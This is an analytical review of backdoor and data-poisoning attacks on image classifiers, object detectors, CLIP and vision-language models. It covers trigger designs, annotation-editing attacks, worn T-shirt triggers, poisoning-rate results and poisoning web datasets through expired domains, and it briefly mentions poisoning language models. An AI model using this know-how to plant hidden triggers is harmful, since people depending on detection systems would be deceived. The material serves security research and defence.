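Even a faint trigger can be found in the training images. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) describes an attack that keeps the trigger out of those images entirely. The attacker alters pictures of the target class too slightly for a person to notice, but in a way that makes an inner layer of the network produce nearly the same values as it does for pictures of another class with the trigger. When the victim trains a model on these altered pictures with their correct labels, the model also learns to put pictures with the trigger in the target class.

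One test of the hidden-trigger attack used pairs of ImageNet classes and an older network, AlexNet, with only its last layer retrained. The trigger was a small coloured patch that covered less than 2% of the image. The poisoned models were 98.2% accurate on clean images. When the patch was present, they correctly classified only 43.7% of images from the class under attack, compared with 98.7% for clean models. The ordinary method, which stamps the patch on training images and gives them wrong labels, lowered this to 42.4% with the same number of poisoned images, so hiding the trigger made the attack only slightly less effective in this test.

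However, the conditions were unusually favourable to the attacker. The method works only if the attacker knows the network's inner layers and the victim leaves them mostly unchanged. Retraining three layers instead of one weakened the attack, raising accuracy on images with the patch from 50.4% to 64.6%. The attack was also much less effective when the trigger had to work on many kinds of object. In a test with 20 classes, the attack success rate was 69.3% for one chosen class but 30.7% when the object could belong to any class.

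*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) reports that this attack doesn't work on networks trained from scratch, and presents one that does, including on ImageNet and on networks whose design the attacker doesn't know. The new attack alters correctly labelled images so that training on them changes the weights in much the same way as training on stamped and mislabelled images would. The attacker has to do more work, including retraining a model of their own while preparing the poisoned images.

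### Warping the image

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) used a trigger that warps the whole image very slightly without adding anything to it. People are bad at noticing such small distortions, but a network can learn to recognize a particular one. On CIFAR-10, the poisoned model had a clean accuracy of 94.15% and an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.55%.

In a test of how visible the trigger was, forty people learned how the attack worked, then tried to tell 25 ordinary traffic signs from 25 altered versions. They were wrong 28.0% of the time with warping, and at most 7.7% of the time with four older kinds of trigger, including patches and blending. They took 38.6% of the warped signs for genuine, where guessing would give 50%. Warping is hard to see, but a round sign that isn't quite round can give it away. A reviewer who hasn't learned about warping would probably do worse.

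Nguyen and Tran assume that the attacker trains the model and delivers it finished, so their results don't show that poisoned images alone would be enough to plant the trigger. At first, their models learned tiny pixel-level traces of the editing instead of the warp, and Neural Cleanse, a backdoor scanner, flagged the models. They then added training images with other random warps and correct labels, which forced the models to learn the intended warp. When they made the warp too slight, the attack success rate fell because the poisoned images acted like ordinary labelling mistakes.

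An attacker also can't wear a warp as a trigger. The warp still worked in photographs, with an attack success rate of 96% when the researchers displayed 50 altured images on a screen and photographed them with a phone. But the attacker has to edit an image and show it to the camera, which is much harder on a street than putting a sticker on a sign.

### Newer models

The success rates above all come from convolutional networks. Many current image models are vision transformers, which divide an image into small squares and learn how to combine information from all of them. The 10,000-image example should apply to them too, because it depends only on the loss and the labels, but none of the results above test this. The hidden-trigger and warping attacks depend on details of what a network computes, so their success rates could be quite different on a transformer.

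Dunnett and colleagues' 2026 experiments on detectors, described earlier, are evidence that the basic attack still works on some widely used designs, though FCOS and Faster R-CNN both date from the 2010s. Attackers also have more kinds of triggers to choose from. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, cites attacks that hide the trigger in an image's frequencies (the fine and coarse patterns that make it up) and a physical attack that uses temperature.

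## How a detector is taught to call a person something else

A classifier's training image has one label, so an attacker only has to change one word, but a detector's training image has a list of labeled boxes, and the attacker must choose which to edit and where to put the trigger. For the teddy bear case, the simplest edit is to paste a bull's-eye onto a person and change (person, 120, 40, 220, 240) to (teddy bear, 120, 40, 220, 240). The coordinates stay the same because the attacker wants the model to still find the person but label them a teddy bear.

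Chan and colleagues give two reasons why poisoning a detector is harder than poisoning a classifier. A classifier only has to link the trigger to one answer for the whole image, while a detector has to learn which of several objects the trigger affects. Detectors also have more parts. Faster R-CNN, for example, proposes regions that might contain an object and then classifies each one. One-stage detectors such as YOLO predict boxes and classes together.

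A detector also scores far more candidate boxes than it outputs. During training, a matching rule assigns candidates to an annotated object or to the background, and each candidate's loss depends on that assignment. An attacker who can only edit the annotations cannot control the rule, so the same edit can work well on one detector and badly on another.

### Four ways to edit the annotations

Chan and colleagues assume that the attacker can publish a poisoned dataset but can't interfere with the victim's training. To see how their four attacks work, suppose an image has three annotated objects:

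- (person, 120, 40, 220, 240)
- (car, 300, 150, 500, 270)
- (dog, 240, 200, 300, 240)

If the attacker is interested in the class "person", the edits are:

| Attack | Position of the trigger | Change to the annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Object generation | Anywhere, say centred on (400, 100) | Add (person, 385, 70, 415, 130) |
| Regional misclassification | Top-left corner of the car's box and of the dog's box | Relabel the car and the dog "person" |
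| Global misclassification | Top-left corner of the whole image | Relabel the car and the dog "person" |
| Object disappearance | Top-left corner of the person's box | Delete the person |

The generation attack teaches the model to report a person where there is only a small trigger pattern. The added box is centred on the trigger but larger, because a box the size of the trigger would be implausibly small for a person. The disappearance attack teaches the model to treat a person with the trigger as part of the background, without using any wrong label.

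The regional and global attacks change the annotations in the same way. The regional attack puts a trigger on every object it relabels, while the global attack uses a single trigger that has to affect objects on the other side of the image.

APL's bull's-eye is closest to regional misclassification, but almost all of Chan and colleagues' experiments did the opposite, making the detector label cars, dogs and other objects as people. The one exception used "sheep" as the target class, and the regional attack had an ASR of 85.2%, compared with 88.2% for "person" in the same setting. This experiment is the closest the paper comes to the teddy bear case, because the attack relabelled every object that wasn't already a sheep, including people.

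Another difference is that the regional attack is meant to work on any object, whereas the bull's-eye worked only on people. An attacker who relabels only people might still end up with a model that calls a car with a bull's-eye a teddy bear, since nothing in the training set contradicts this. The obvious remedy is to add images of cars, dogs and chairs that have a bull's-eye and keep their correct labels. The model can then fit all the labels only by checking for both the bull's-eye and a person.

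### How well the four attacks worked

The trigger in the main experiments was a small chessboard pattern, which the team blended into the images at half strength (*α* = 0.5). They tested Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 on COCO and on PASCAL VOC, an older and smaller dataset with 20 classes. The table shows the results for Faster R-CNN, and its last column is for models the team poisoned on COCO and then trained further on clean VOC images.

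| Attack | Poisoning rate | Trigger width (pixels) | ASR on VOC | ASR on COCO | ASR after clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 10% | 9 | 98.1% | 95.4% | 93.8% |
| Regional misclassification | 30% | 29 | 88.2% | 62.8% | 18.1% |
| Global misclassification | 30% | 49 | 61.5% | 47.4% | 13.9% |
| Disappearance | 20% | 29 | 67.3% | 80.0% | 63.0% |

Generation is the easiest attack even though it had the smallest trigger and the lowest poisoning rate. The model only has to recognize the trigger, whereas in the other attacks the trigger must also override the visual evidence of what the object is. Global misclassification is probably the hardest because the trigger may be far from the objects.

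The chessboard trigger could hide a person from a detector just by covering them. The team therefore also tested the trigger on unpoisoned detectors, where fewer than 5% of people stopped being detected as people, so the poisoning accounts for nearly all of the effect.

The regional attack's lower ASR on COCO is partly due to how the team counted successes. A relabelled object counts as a success only if the detector draws a "person" box with confidence and IoU both above 0.5. COCO has many small objects that detectors tend to miss, and each missed object counts as a failed attack.

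The trigger's exact position on the object mattered little, which helps an attacker who plans to wear it. When the team moved the trigger from the corner of the box to a random place inside it, in both training and testing, the regional attack's ASR on VOC was 88.3%, almost unchanged.

### Why clean training removes some attacks and not others

The last column of the table shows whether a backdoor in a downloaded detector would survive fine-tuning, in which the victim continues training the model on their own clean data.

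The generation attack remained almost as effective, with an ASR of 93.8% for Faster R-CNN and 92.1% for YOLOv3. The ASR for regional misclassification fell to 18.1% and 17.6%, respectively. The baseline for Faster R-CNN is 62.8% rather than 88.2%, because the team poisoned these models on COCO. The test images also changed from COCO to VOC, so even this comparison isn't exact.

Chan and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model has to learn for each attack. Generating a person depends only on the trigger, which looks the same in both datasets. Relabelling depends on the trigger and the object's own features, and the two datasets can define the same class differently. In VOC, for instance, the class "tv" includes computer monitors and laptops, while COCO has a separate class for laptops. After fine-tuning, the model classified only 5% of the objects in VOC's "tv" class as people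 when they had the trigger, compared with 38% of cars.

This explains why televisions did worse than cars, but probably not the whole drop. Cars look much the same in both datasets, yet the attack's 38% on cars is well below the 62.8% it achieved across all classes before fine-tuning. The drop is probably also due to fine-tuning on thousands of clean cars, which strengthens the model's tendency to label them as cars. The trigger has to override that tendency to relabel a car, but not to make the model detect a person on an empty road, where there is no correct label to compete with.

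The teddy bear backdoor might therefore fade if the victim fine-tuned the model on clean photographs of people. A backdoor that hides people seems more durable. The disappearance attack still had an ASR of 63.0% after fine-tuning, perhaps because "person" means nearly the same thing in both datasets.

### One object, two labels

Even a relabelling attack with a near-perfect ASR can fail to remove the correct label. As described earlier, Dunnett and colleagues trained detectors on COCO with the regional attack from *BadDet* and found many objects with two boxes, one under the target class and one under the true class. To measure this, they introduced the true detection rate (TDR):

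$$\text{TDR} = \frac{\text{triggered objects still detected under their true class}}{\text{all triggered objects}}$$

Suppose 200 people wear a bull's-eye. If 190 of them get a "teddy bear" box and 120 get a "person" box, the ASR is 95% and the TDR is 60%. The two can add up to more than 100% because one person can get both boxes. An attacker who wants the "teddy bear" box to replace the "person" box needs a high ASR and a low TDR.

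The duplicate rates given earlier for FCOS (75.94%) and Faster R-CNN (44.74%) are TDRs. DINO, a newer transformer-based detector, had a TDR of 58.34%, also with an ASR above 99%.

Chan and colleagues had looked for this problem less directly in 2022, by computing the mAP on triggered images against the original, correct labels. If detectors kept reporting triggered cars as cars, this mAP would stay fairly high. For the regional attack on Faster R-CNN and COCO, it was only 5.3%, compared with 36.1% on clean images. This suggests most of the correct boxes had disappeared or become very unreliable, which is hard to reconcile with a TDR of 44.74%.

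The two experiments differed, however. Chan and colleagues put a trigger on every object in a poisoned image that wasn't a person. Dunnett and colleagues poisoned one object per image and scaled the trigger to a tenth of the object's shorter side, up to 24 pixels. They also left out objects less than 40 pixels across, which would have needed a trigger smaller than 4 pixels. Leaving out these small, easily missed objects probably accounts for much of the gap between their ASR of over 99% and the original 62.8%. Duplicate labels are clearly a problem for the attack in the 2026 version, but it is uncertain how common they were in the 2022 version.

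Dunnett and colleagues attribute the duplicates to the rule that matches candidate boxes to objects. FCOS and Faster R-CNN can match several candidates to one object, which spreads the changed label's effect over all of them, and some may keep the old class. According to the paper, DINO and YOLO match only one candidate to each object, which concentrates the effect on a single box.

Their experiments on traffic signs fit this explanation. With the trigger in the same position in training and testing, the attack from *BadDet* had a TDR of 3.14% on YOLOv5 and 5.77% on DINO, but 34.46% on FCOS and 85.74% on Faster R-CNN. Their COCO results fit less well, since DINO had more duplicates than Faster R-CNN. The matching rule may well matter, but the dataset must matter too.

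### Is poisoning the data enough?

Dunnett and colleagues tested on traffic signs whether an attacker could get rid of duplicate labels by poisoning more images. For DINO and YOLOv5, the duplicates became rare at poisoning rates above 50%. For FCOS and Faster R-CNN, they persisted even when the team poisoned every image that had a suitable object. Most attacks that hide objects still failed at higher rates, and the higher rates tended to lower the mAP on clean images. The team concludes that data poisoning alone is an unreliable way to put strong backdoors into detectors.

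Their alternative, BadDet+, changes the training loss as well as the data. The attacker adds a penalty for every predicted box that overlaps a triggered object and still gives its true class a high score:

$$P = \sum -\log\left[1-\sigma(z-\tau)\right], \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here *z* is the box's score for the true class and *τ* is a threshold. If *τ* is 0, a score of 3 for "person" gives a penalty of 3.05 and a score of −3 gives a penalty of only 0.05, so training pushes the score down until it is well below the threshold. For detectors with softmax, the formula uses the true class's score relative to the other classes' scores. The total loss is the detector's ordinary loss plus *λP*, where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty.

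The penalty applies to all the overlapping boxes, including those that would otherwise have kept the old label. The poisoned annotations determine what replaces the true class. The model learns to output "teddy bear" if the attacker has changed the labels to "teddy bear", and to output nothing if the attacker has deleted the annotations.

On COCO, BadDet+ lowered the TDR to between 1.54% and 3.18% while keeping the ASR above 97%. It reduced DINO's clean mAP by 5.7 points, from 50.4% to 44.69%, but FCOS's by only about one point.

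This attack needs a much more powerful attacker, because someone who uploads poisoned images to a public dataset can't add a term to the victim's loss. Dunnett and colleagues defend assuming such an attacker because developers often hire others to train their models, rent cloud services or start from downloaded weights. That is true, but BadDet+ still provides no evidence about what poisoned images can do on their own.

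Some results in the same paper show that data poisoning can work well. On YOLOv5, the original attack beat BadDet+, with a higher ASR (96.57% against 91.97%) and a lower TDR (3.14% against 7.54%). On DINO, deleting the annotations of triggered traffic signs was enough to hide 94.40% of them. The paper is right to call data poisoning "unreliable", since the attacker may not know which detector the victim will use, but calling it "insufficient", as the paper also does, is too strong.

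### Leaving every annotation correct

All of these attacks leave visible errors in the annotations, such as a person without a box. Cheng and colleagues (2023) avoided this by pasting triggers into the background of training images and leaving the annotations unchanged. Because there is no object at the trigger, the model learns to associate the trigger with the absence of objects. When the trigger appears on a real object, the model may fail to detect the object.

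The attack depends heavily on the trigger's size. In Dunnett and colleagues' tests on COCO, it hid 51–62% of objects when the trigger was the same size as in training, but only 32–38% when the trigger's size varied with the object's. Training with triggers of random sizes raised the rate for varying triggers to 55–80%, but on DINO it also lowered the clean mAP from 44.09% to 38.49%, compared with 50.4% for an unpoisoned model. A reviewer who checks every box against its object will find nothing wrong, although the pasted triggers remain visible.

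### Hiding behind a T-shirt

A trigger that works when pasted into an image file may not work on a real object, because the camera may capture it from an angle, in bad light, from far away or on creased fabric.

Worn triggers were first used against classifiers, as with Chen and colleagues' glasses, described earlier. Wenger and colleagues (2021) also studied physical triggers for face recognition. *Dangerous Cloak* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2022) applied worn triggers to detectors. It cites an earlier attack that made a detector label a person holding an umbrella overhead as "traffic light", but its own attack was meant to make the detector miss the person altogether.

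The researchers' trigger was a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear, which they bought online for about $3.50. They filmed three volunteers wearing this shirt and others, and turned the videos into 502 training images. They drew a box around everyone except the person in the blue shirt. Because people in black and yellow shirts with the same bear also got boxes, the model had to learn to respond only to the combination of the bear and the colour. The same method could make a bull's-eye trigger work only when it appears on a person.

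The poisoned images made up about 3% of the training set. The team later added 50 more, taken in poor light or from a distance, which raised YOLOv3's average attack success rate from 85.88% to 97.88%.

To test the backdoor, they filmed 17 short videos in places such as a meeting room, a corridor, a car park entrance and a basketball court. The person in the blue shirt was up to 10 metres from the camera. The average attack success rate was between 97% and 99% for YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and CenterNet, another one-stage detector. The detectors still detected other people, including those in bear T-shirts of different colours, and their mean average precision on clean images didn't fall noticeably.

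In one video, people walked away from the camera, and the detectors correctly found the wearer because the bear was out of sight. This is good evidence that the models had learned the trigger rather than the person or the place. The need to keep the bear visible is also a practical weakness for someone who wants to hide from several cameras at once.

The videos contain about 11,400 frames, but the team recorded at 60 frames per second, so each frame is nearly identical to the one before. The test is better thought of as 17 scenes with a single kind of shirt. Ma and colleagues were very successful within those scenes. For comparison, they list success rates of 17–64% for printed adversarial patches that hide people from YOLOv2, though those tests used different footage and an older detector.

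Faster R-CNN was much harder to fool with the same poisoned images. The average ASR was only 14.26%, and about three-quarters of that came from two car park videos. Ma and colleagues again point to how the detector chooses its training examples. A person without a box counts as background, but Faster R-CNN trains on only a small random sample of background regions, which rarely includes that person.

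Taking control of the training allowed two changes that raised the average to 94%. The first forced the detector to train on the wearer as an example of background. The second added a loss term that made the network represent the wearer the same way as a plain grey block.

Chan and colleagues hid 67.3% of people in VOC from Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, by editing only the training data. Ma and colleagues say that data poisoning alone can't plant this kind of backdoor in two-stage detectors, but their experiment doesn't establish that. Chan and colleagues used a poisoning rate of 20%, compared with about 3% for Ma and colleagues, and their trigger was a pasted chessboard instead of a real shirt. Either difference could explain their better result.

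The T-shirt backdoor also survived further training fairly well. When the team retrained the CenterNet model on mostly clean images to recognize elephants and stop signs, the attack success rate fell from 98.95% to 78.54%. Chan and colleagues' disappearance attack was durable too.

### From pasted triggers to real ones

Ma and colleagues trained on photographs of the real shirt. Most attackers would find it easier to paste a picture of the trigger into existing images, but Doan and colleagues (2024) showed that backdoors made this way tend to work less well on real objects. Dunnett and colleagues repeated the comparison. They pasted a blue square onto traffic signs for training, then tested the models on both edited images and Doan and colleagues' photographs of signs with a physical trigger. The results for the relabelling attack from *BadDet* were:

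| Detector | ASR, pasted trigger | ASR, physical trigger | TDR, pasted trigger | TDR, physical trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 93.25% | 79.79% | 34.46% | 81.24% |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.74% | 94.06% | 85.74% | 99.01% |
| DINO | 94.05% | 79.83% | 5.77% | 22.18% |
| YOLOv5 | 96.57% | 82.08% | 3.14% | 21.77% |

The attack success rate alone understates the gap. With a physical trigger, FCOS still correctly labeled four out of five signs, and Faster R-CNN nearly all of them. The physical trigger usually added the wrong label without removing the right one.

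Controlling training narrows this gap but doesn't close it. With BadDet+, FCOS had a TDR of 6.75% on the edited images and 44.41% on the physical signs. When the aim was to hide the signs, BadDet+ had an attack success rate of 93.77% on edited images and 59.59% on physical signs. Some of this difference may come from the photographs, since the two sets of signs differ in more than the trigger.

Doan and colleagues' solution is to paste pictures of objects with a real trigger into empty parts of the training images. In Dunnett and colleagues' tests, this was the only relabelling attack that had a higher ASR with physical triggers than with pasted ones on all four detectors. On FCOS, for example, the ASR was 76.71% with physical triggers and 59.98% with pasted ones. Training on pictures of the real trigger therefore seems to help, although the attack from *BadDet* still had a higher ASR than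 this one on the physical signs with every detector.

Trigger size also matters, because a trigger looks smaller from further away. Qian, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World*, attribute most real-world failures to fixed-size triggers. They scale the trigger to the object it sits on. They also search for the visual noise most likely to make the detector return to the correct label, add it to poisoned images and train the detector to give the wrong answer anyway. They report that these changes raise the ASR in the real world. But size can't be the whole problem, since Dunnett and colleagues also scaled their triggers and still found a large gap.

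### A mug seen from several sides

*DETOUR*, from April 2026, uses a real mug as the trigger. The attacker photographs it from several angles, then pastes the photographs into training images at random sizes and in various places. This is meant to teach the model to recognize the mug wherever it appears. As with BadDet+, the attacker controls the entire training process and gives the victim a finished model.

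The researchers first showed how poorly a backdoor can work without this variety. They trained DETR, a transformer-based detector, to relabel everything in an image "person" when a trigger 50 pixels wide appeared in the top-left corner of a 640-pixel-wide image. The attack success rate was 85.23% with the trigger in that corner, but it averaged only 4.45% when they moved the trigger across the image in steps of 50 pixels, because the model had learned to respond to it almost only in the corner.

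With the varied photographs of the mug, the attack success rate was 84.72% when the mug was in the corner and averaged 82.60% across the image. With a mug 70 pixels wide, the average was 78.50%. Mean average precision on clean images fell only from 72.24% to 70.19%. The poisoning rate was 30% for this attack, but 70% for attacks that hide objects. Someone who could only contribute images to somebody else's dataset would find it hard to reach 70%.

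The ASR in these tests uses a loose definition of success. Under the paper's formula, an image counts as a success if at least one object that isn't a person gets a "person" box, even if five other objects in it keep their correct labels. It counts even if the relabelled object also has a correct box. Finding out whether the mug replaces correct labels or only adds "person" labels would require a TDR.

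The researchers describe the attack as practical for real cameras, but they tested it by pasting photographs of the mug into COCO images. This is a fair test of angle, size and position, but it leaves out shadows, motion blur and a hand covering half the mug, any of which could make a real mug less effective as a trigger.

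## How many poisoned images are needed, and how they get in

The detector attacks in the last section mostly used high poisoning rates, from 10–30% in Chan and colleagues' work to 70% in *DETOUR*. Classifiers can be backdoored at far lower rates. In 2017, Chen and colleagues planted a backdoor in a face-recognition model with 57 images among about 600,000.

### Rate and number

*Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026), a paper on training clean models from poisoned data, gives the usual definition of the poisoning rate:

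$$\rho = \frac{N_p}{N}$$

The poisoning rate is *N<sub>p</sub>*/*N*, where *N<sub>p</sub>* is the number of poisoned images and *N* is the total number of images. At a rate of 1%, a set of 10,000 images contains 100 poisoned ones. At 0.01%, a set of 400 million contains 40,000. The rate in the larger set is 100 times lower, but the attacker has to place 400 times as many images.

The attacker's work depends on how many images must be poisoned, but how easily someone would find them by chance depends on the fraction of the training set that is poisoned. A reviewer who looks at 1,000 random images should see about ten poisoned ones in the smaller set and will probably see none in the larger.

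Papers calculate the poisoning rate in different ways. For clean-label attacks, *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) gives it as a percentage of the target class alone. With ten classes of equal size, 10% of one class is only 1% of the dataset. Dunnett and colleagues point out that in detector research, the term "poisoning rate" means different things for different attacks.

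Reporting poisoned images as a share of the whole dataset can make an attack look more surprising than it is. Chen and colleagues' 57 poisoned images were about 0.01% of the dataset, but they all carried the same person's name. The dataset covered 1,283 people, with an average of about 470 images each, so for a typical target the poisoned images would be roughly a tenth of the images under that name.

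### What experiments have needed

The trigger in that experiment was a picture of glasses pasted onto faces, and the ASR was about 90%.

In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) attacked CLIP, a model that learns from images with captions instead of a fixed list of classes. CLIP turns each image and caption into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists of a matching pair similar. It classifies a new image by picking the description, such as "a photo of a dog", whose list is most similar to the image's. Carlini and Terzis pasted a small checkerboard patch onto various images and gave them captions about the target class. With 300 poisoned pairs among 3 million, adding the patch to a new image made CLIP choose the target class about half the time.

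Several recent papers on defences and model internals also report attack success rates (ASR) at low poisoning rates. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that some ready-made poisoned classifiers had a mediocre ASR at a poisoning rate of 1%, and that attacks at lower rates generally failed. *RPP* (2026) reports a high ASR at 0.3% on a dataset with very uneven class sizes. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) and *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) study poisoned versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images.

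| Study | Task and model | Poisoning | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2017 | Face recognition, DeepID | 0.01% (57 of about 600,000) | About 90% |
| Carlini and Terzis, 2021 | Image-caption matching, CLIP | 0.01% (300 of 3 million) | About 50% |
| *BackdoorVLM*, 2025 | Vision and language, LLaVA-1.5 | About 5% | High for image triggers that did poorly at 1% |
| *CIS-BA*, 2025 | Object detection, YOLOv3 | 0.9% | Levels off above this rate |
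| *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, 2026 | Classification, ViT-B-16 | 1% (500 to 1,000 images) | 40–70% for the weaker models |
| *RPP*, 2026 | Classification, uneven classes | 0.3% | Over 95% |
| *Test-Time Attention Purification*, 2026 | Vision and language, LLaVA-7B | 0.1% | 0% |

The rows differ in trigger, dataset, training method and the attacker's goal, so they don't show that newer models are harder to poison. For example, the vision transformer tests included subtle triggers such as WaNet's warp, whereas a pair of sunglasses in the middle of a face is obvious.

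Making a model misread one particular photograph takes even fewer images. Chen and colleagues did it with five variations of the photograph labeled with another person's name, and succeeded in all ten repetitions. Carlini and Terzis achieved a 40% success rate with three poisoned image-caption pairs among 3 million. These attacks have no trigger that the attacker could put on other pictures, so they are weak evidence of how many images are needed for a bull's-eye that has to work on anybody.

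### What changes the number

A trigger needs fewer poisoned images if it is more visible, whether in training or in use. In one test, Chen and colleagues blended a cartoon into the poisoned training images at 2% opacity. When they then showed the model the cartoon at 20% opacity, 230 poisoned images gave an ASR of 91.79%. At 10% opacity, it took 577 images to get past 90%. An attacker can therefore sometimes compensate for a fainter trigger by adding more poisoned images. But when the trigger was a random-noise pattern, blended in at 20% opacity for training and 10% in use, even 1,154 images gave an ASR of only 14.17%.

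Larger patches also make the attack stronger, up to a point. Carlini and Terzis tested patches of various sizes on images 224 pixels wide, using 75 poisoned pairs. A patch 2 pixels wide didn't work. The attack began to work at 4 pixels and was stronger at 16, but no stronger at 32.

Whether it's better to keep the patch in one place or vary its position depends on how many images the attacker can poison. With 75 pairs, the model learned a patch that was always in the top-left corner, but learned almost nothing from one that moved around. Above about 300 pairs, varying the position worked much better, and the backdoor then worked wherever the patch appeared. The bull's-eye would need to work anywhere in the picture, since people don't always stand in the same place.

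Attacks need many more poisoned images when those images keep their correct labels. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, two of these clean-label attacks had success rates of 48.18% and 1.78% when 10% of the target class was poisoned. The researchers had to poison half the class to make the attacks strong enough to be worth defending against.

Larger models were easier to poison in Carlini and Terzis's tests. A version of CLIP's image network with 1 million weights never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million learned it in only some training runs, and one with 30 million learned it every time. A larger network presumably has more room for a rare pattern alongside everything else.

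Starting from a model that someone else has trained on clean data is an unreliable defence, because it can make the attack harder or easier. Chen and colleagues retrained only the last layer of VGG-Face, a face-recognition model. To get an ASR above 90% with pasted sunglasses, they needed 230 poisoned images, compared with about 57 when training from scratch. With the noise pattern, however, 11 images gave an ASR of 99.86%, while training from scratch took 115 images to reach 97.43%.

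Data augmentation, the routine flipping and cropping of training images, can move a trigger or cut it off. It badly weakened the corner trigger in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. That was a single clean-label attack, so the result doesn't show how many extra poisoned images other attacks would need.

A higher poisoning rate doesn't always strengthen a backdoor. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyses a simplified model mathematically and finds that a higher rate can strengthen the response to a faint trigger but weaken the response to a strong one. In the same analysis, a higher rate always weakens what the model learns from clean data. The analysis doesn't show whether higher rates also weaken the response to strong triggers in large image networks.

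### Does the number or the rate decide success?

A company can protect itself by collecting more clean images if the attack's success depends on the fraction of training images that are poisoned, because the attacker then has to add more poisoned images to keep up. If success depends on the number of poisoned images instead, a bigger dataset only makes them harder to find.

The number of poisoned images may matter more than their share of the dataset. Clean images don't contain a bull's-eye, so adding more of them doesn't contradict the link between the bull's-eye and "teddy bear". The model also sees every poisoned image once in each pass through the data, whatever the size of the dataset. However, clean images adjust the same weights, and a long enough gap between poisoned images could weaken the link.

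Carlini and Terzis kept the number of poisoned image-caption pairs at 300 and varied the dataset from 50,000 to 3 million pairs, so the poisoning rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. The backdoor was about equally strong at every dataset size. With 75 poisoned pairs, it stayed strong in datasets of up to a million pairs but weakened at two and three million.

To save computing time, the researchers measured the backdoor's strength by how much more alike the model's outputs were for pairs of images with the patch than for pairs of ordinary images. This measure tracks the attack success rate (ASR) but isn't the same thing. Their results suggest that the backdoor needs a minimum number of poisoned images, and that above this minimum the poisoning rate hardly matters within the range tested.

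In their attack on a single photograph, 3 poisoned pairs among 3 million succeeded 40% of the time, while 15 among 15 million succeeded only 20% of the time. If only the number of poisoned pairs mattered, 15 should have done at least as well as 3. But the two datasets come from different sources, and with 32 models per setting, the difference is only about 13 successes versus 6.

Souly, Rando and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 were not. The 250 documents worked on every model, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times more clean data than the smallest.

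No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated this test with triggers in images. Classifier studies usually keep the dataset size fixed and raise the poisoning rate, so the number of poisoned images rises too and the results can't separate the two effects. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) does this by stamping a white square on 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images. The closest recent work is *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), which also attacks CLIP but puts its triggers in the captions. Poisoning 50 to 75 of a million image-caption pairs was enough for a trigger phrase to bring up an image of the attacker's chosen class in the top five search results more than 80% of the time.

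In theory, one poisoned example can be enough if it is extreme. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved this for linear models and some simple neural networks. Their attacker picks a random direction and adds one example that lies very far out in that direction. For a linear classifier, its distance *r* from zero must satisfy

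$$r > \frac{1}{2}\left(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + \frac{4}{C}}\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *R* is the greatest distance of any clean example from zero, *τ* limits how closely the clean examples may line up with the random direction, and *C* is a training setting. With 10,000 examples, a *τ* of 0.1 and an ordinary value of *C*, the poisoned example has to lie about 1,000 times further out than any clean one. Doubling the dataset roughly doubles the distance, so a lower poisoning rate requires a more extreme example.

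An ordinary image file can't hold pixels 1,000 times brighter than white. But the formula is a worst case. In the team's tests on standard datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attack success rate reached 100% with much weaker examples. The team did not study whether a simple check for odd examples would catch the attack.

For image-caption models trained on up to 3 million pairs, the number of poisoned images is a better guide to whether an attack works than their share of the dataset. It is not known whether this also holds for ordinary classifiers and detectors, or for the largest datasets. If 300 poisoned pairs still worked among 400 million, the rate would be 0.000075%, but the weaker effect with 75 pairs suggests that dilution eventually matters.

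### How poisoned images get into a dataset

Most experiments assume that the attacker can alter the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could. The largest image datasets are too big, or too legally problematic, to share as files, so the publisher releases a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images. The images at those addresses can change later. When a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put different images there.

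Of the roughly 408 million images listed in LAION-400M, 0.71% were on expired domains. Carlini and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 prices, $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the dataset, or about 40,000 images, and $1,000 would buy control of at least 0.05%. Older datasets tended to be more exposed. For FaceScrub, a set of about 100,000 face images from 2014, $1,000 would buy control of at least 0.61%. Even on the day COYO-700M was released, 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

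This attack only affects people who download the images after the attacker buys the domains. To find out how many people do, the team bought some of the domains and logged the requests without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

Forty thousand images is over 130 times the number that Carlini and Terzis used. But an attacker who buys a domain controls only the pictures, because the captions are in the published list, so the teddy bear backdoor would need addresses whose captions already mention teddy bears.

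Carlini and colleagues tested whether poisoning can work without control of the captions, using their own copy of LAION-400M. By replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, they made a model misclassify one chosen image 60% of the time. They did not test a trigger that works on any image. The $60 therefore covers access to the dataset, and nobody has shown that it is enough to produce a working backdoor. If the published list included a fingerprint of each original image, users could also detect the swap.

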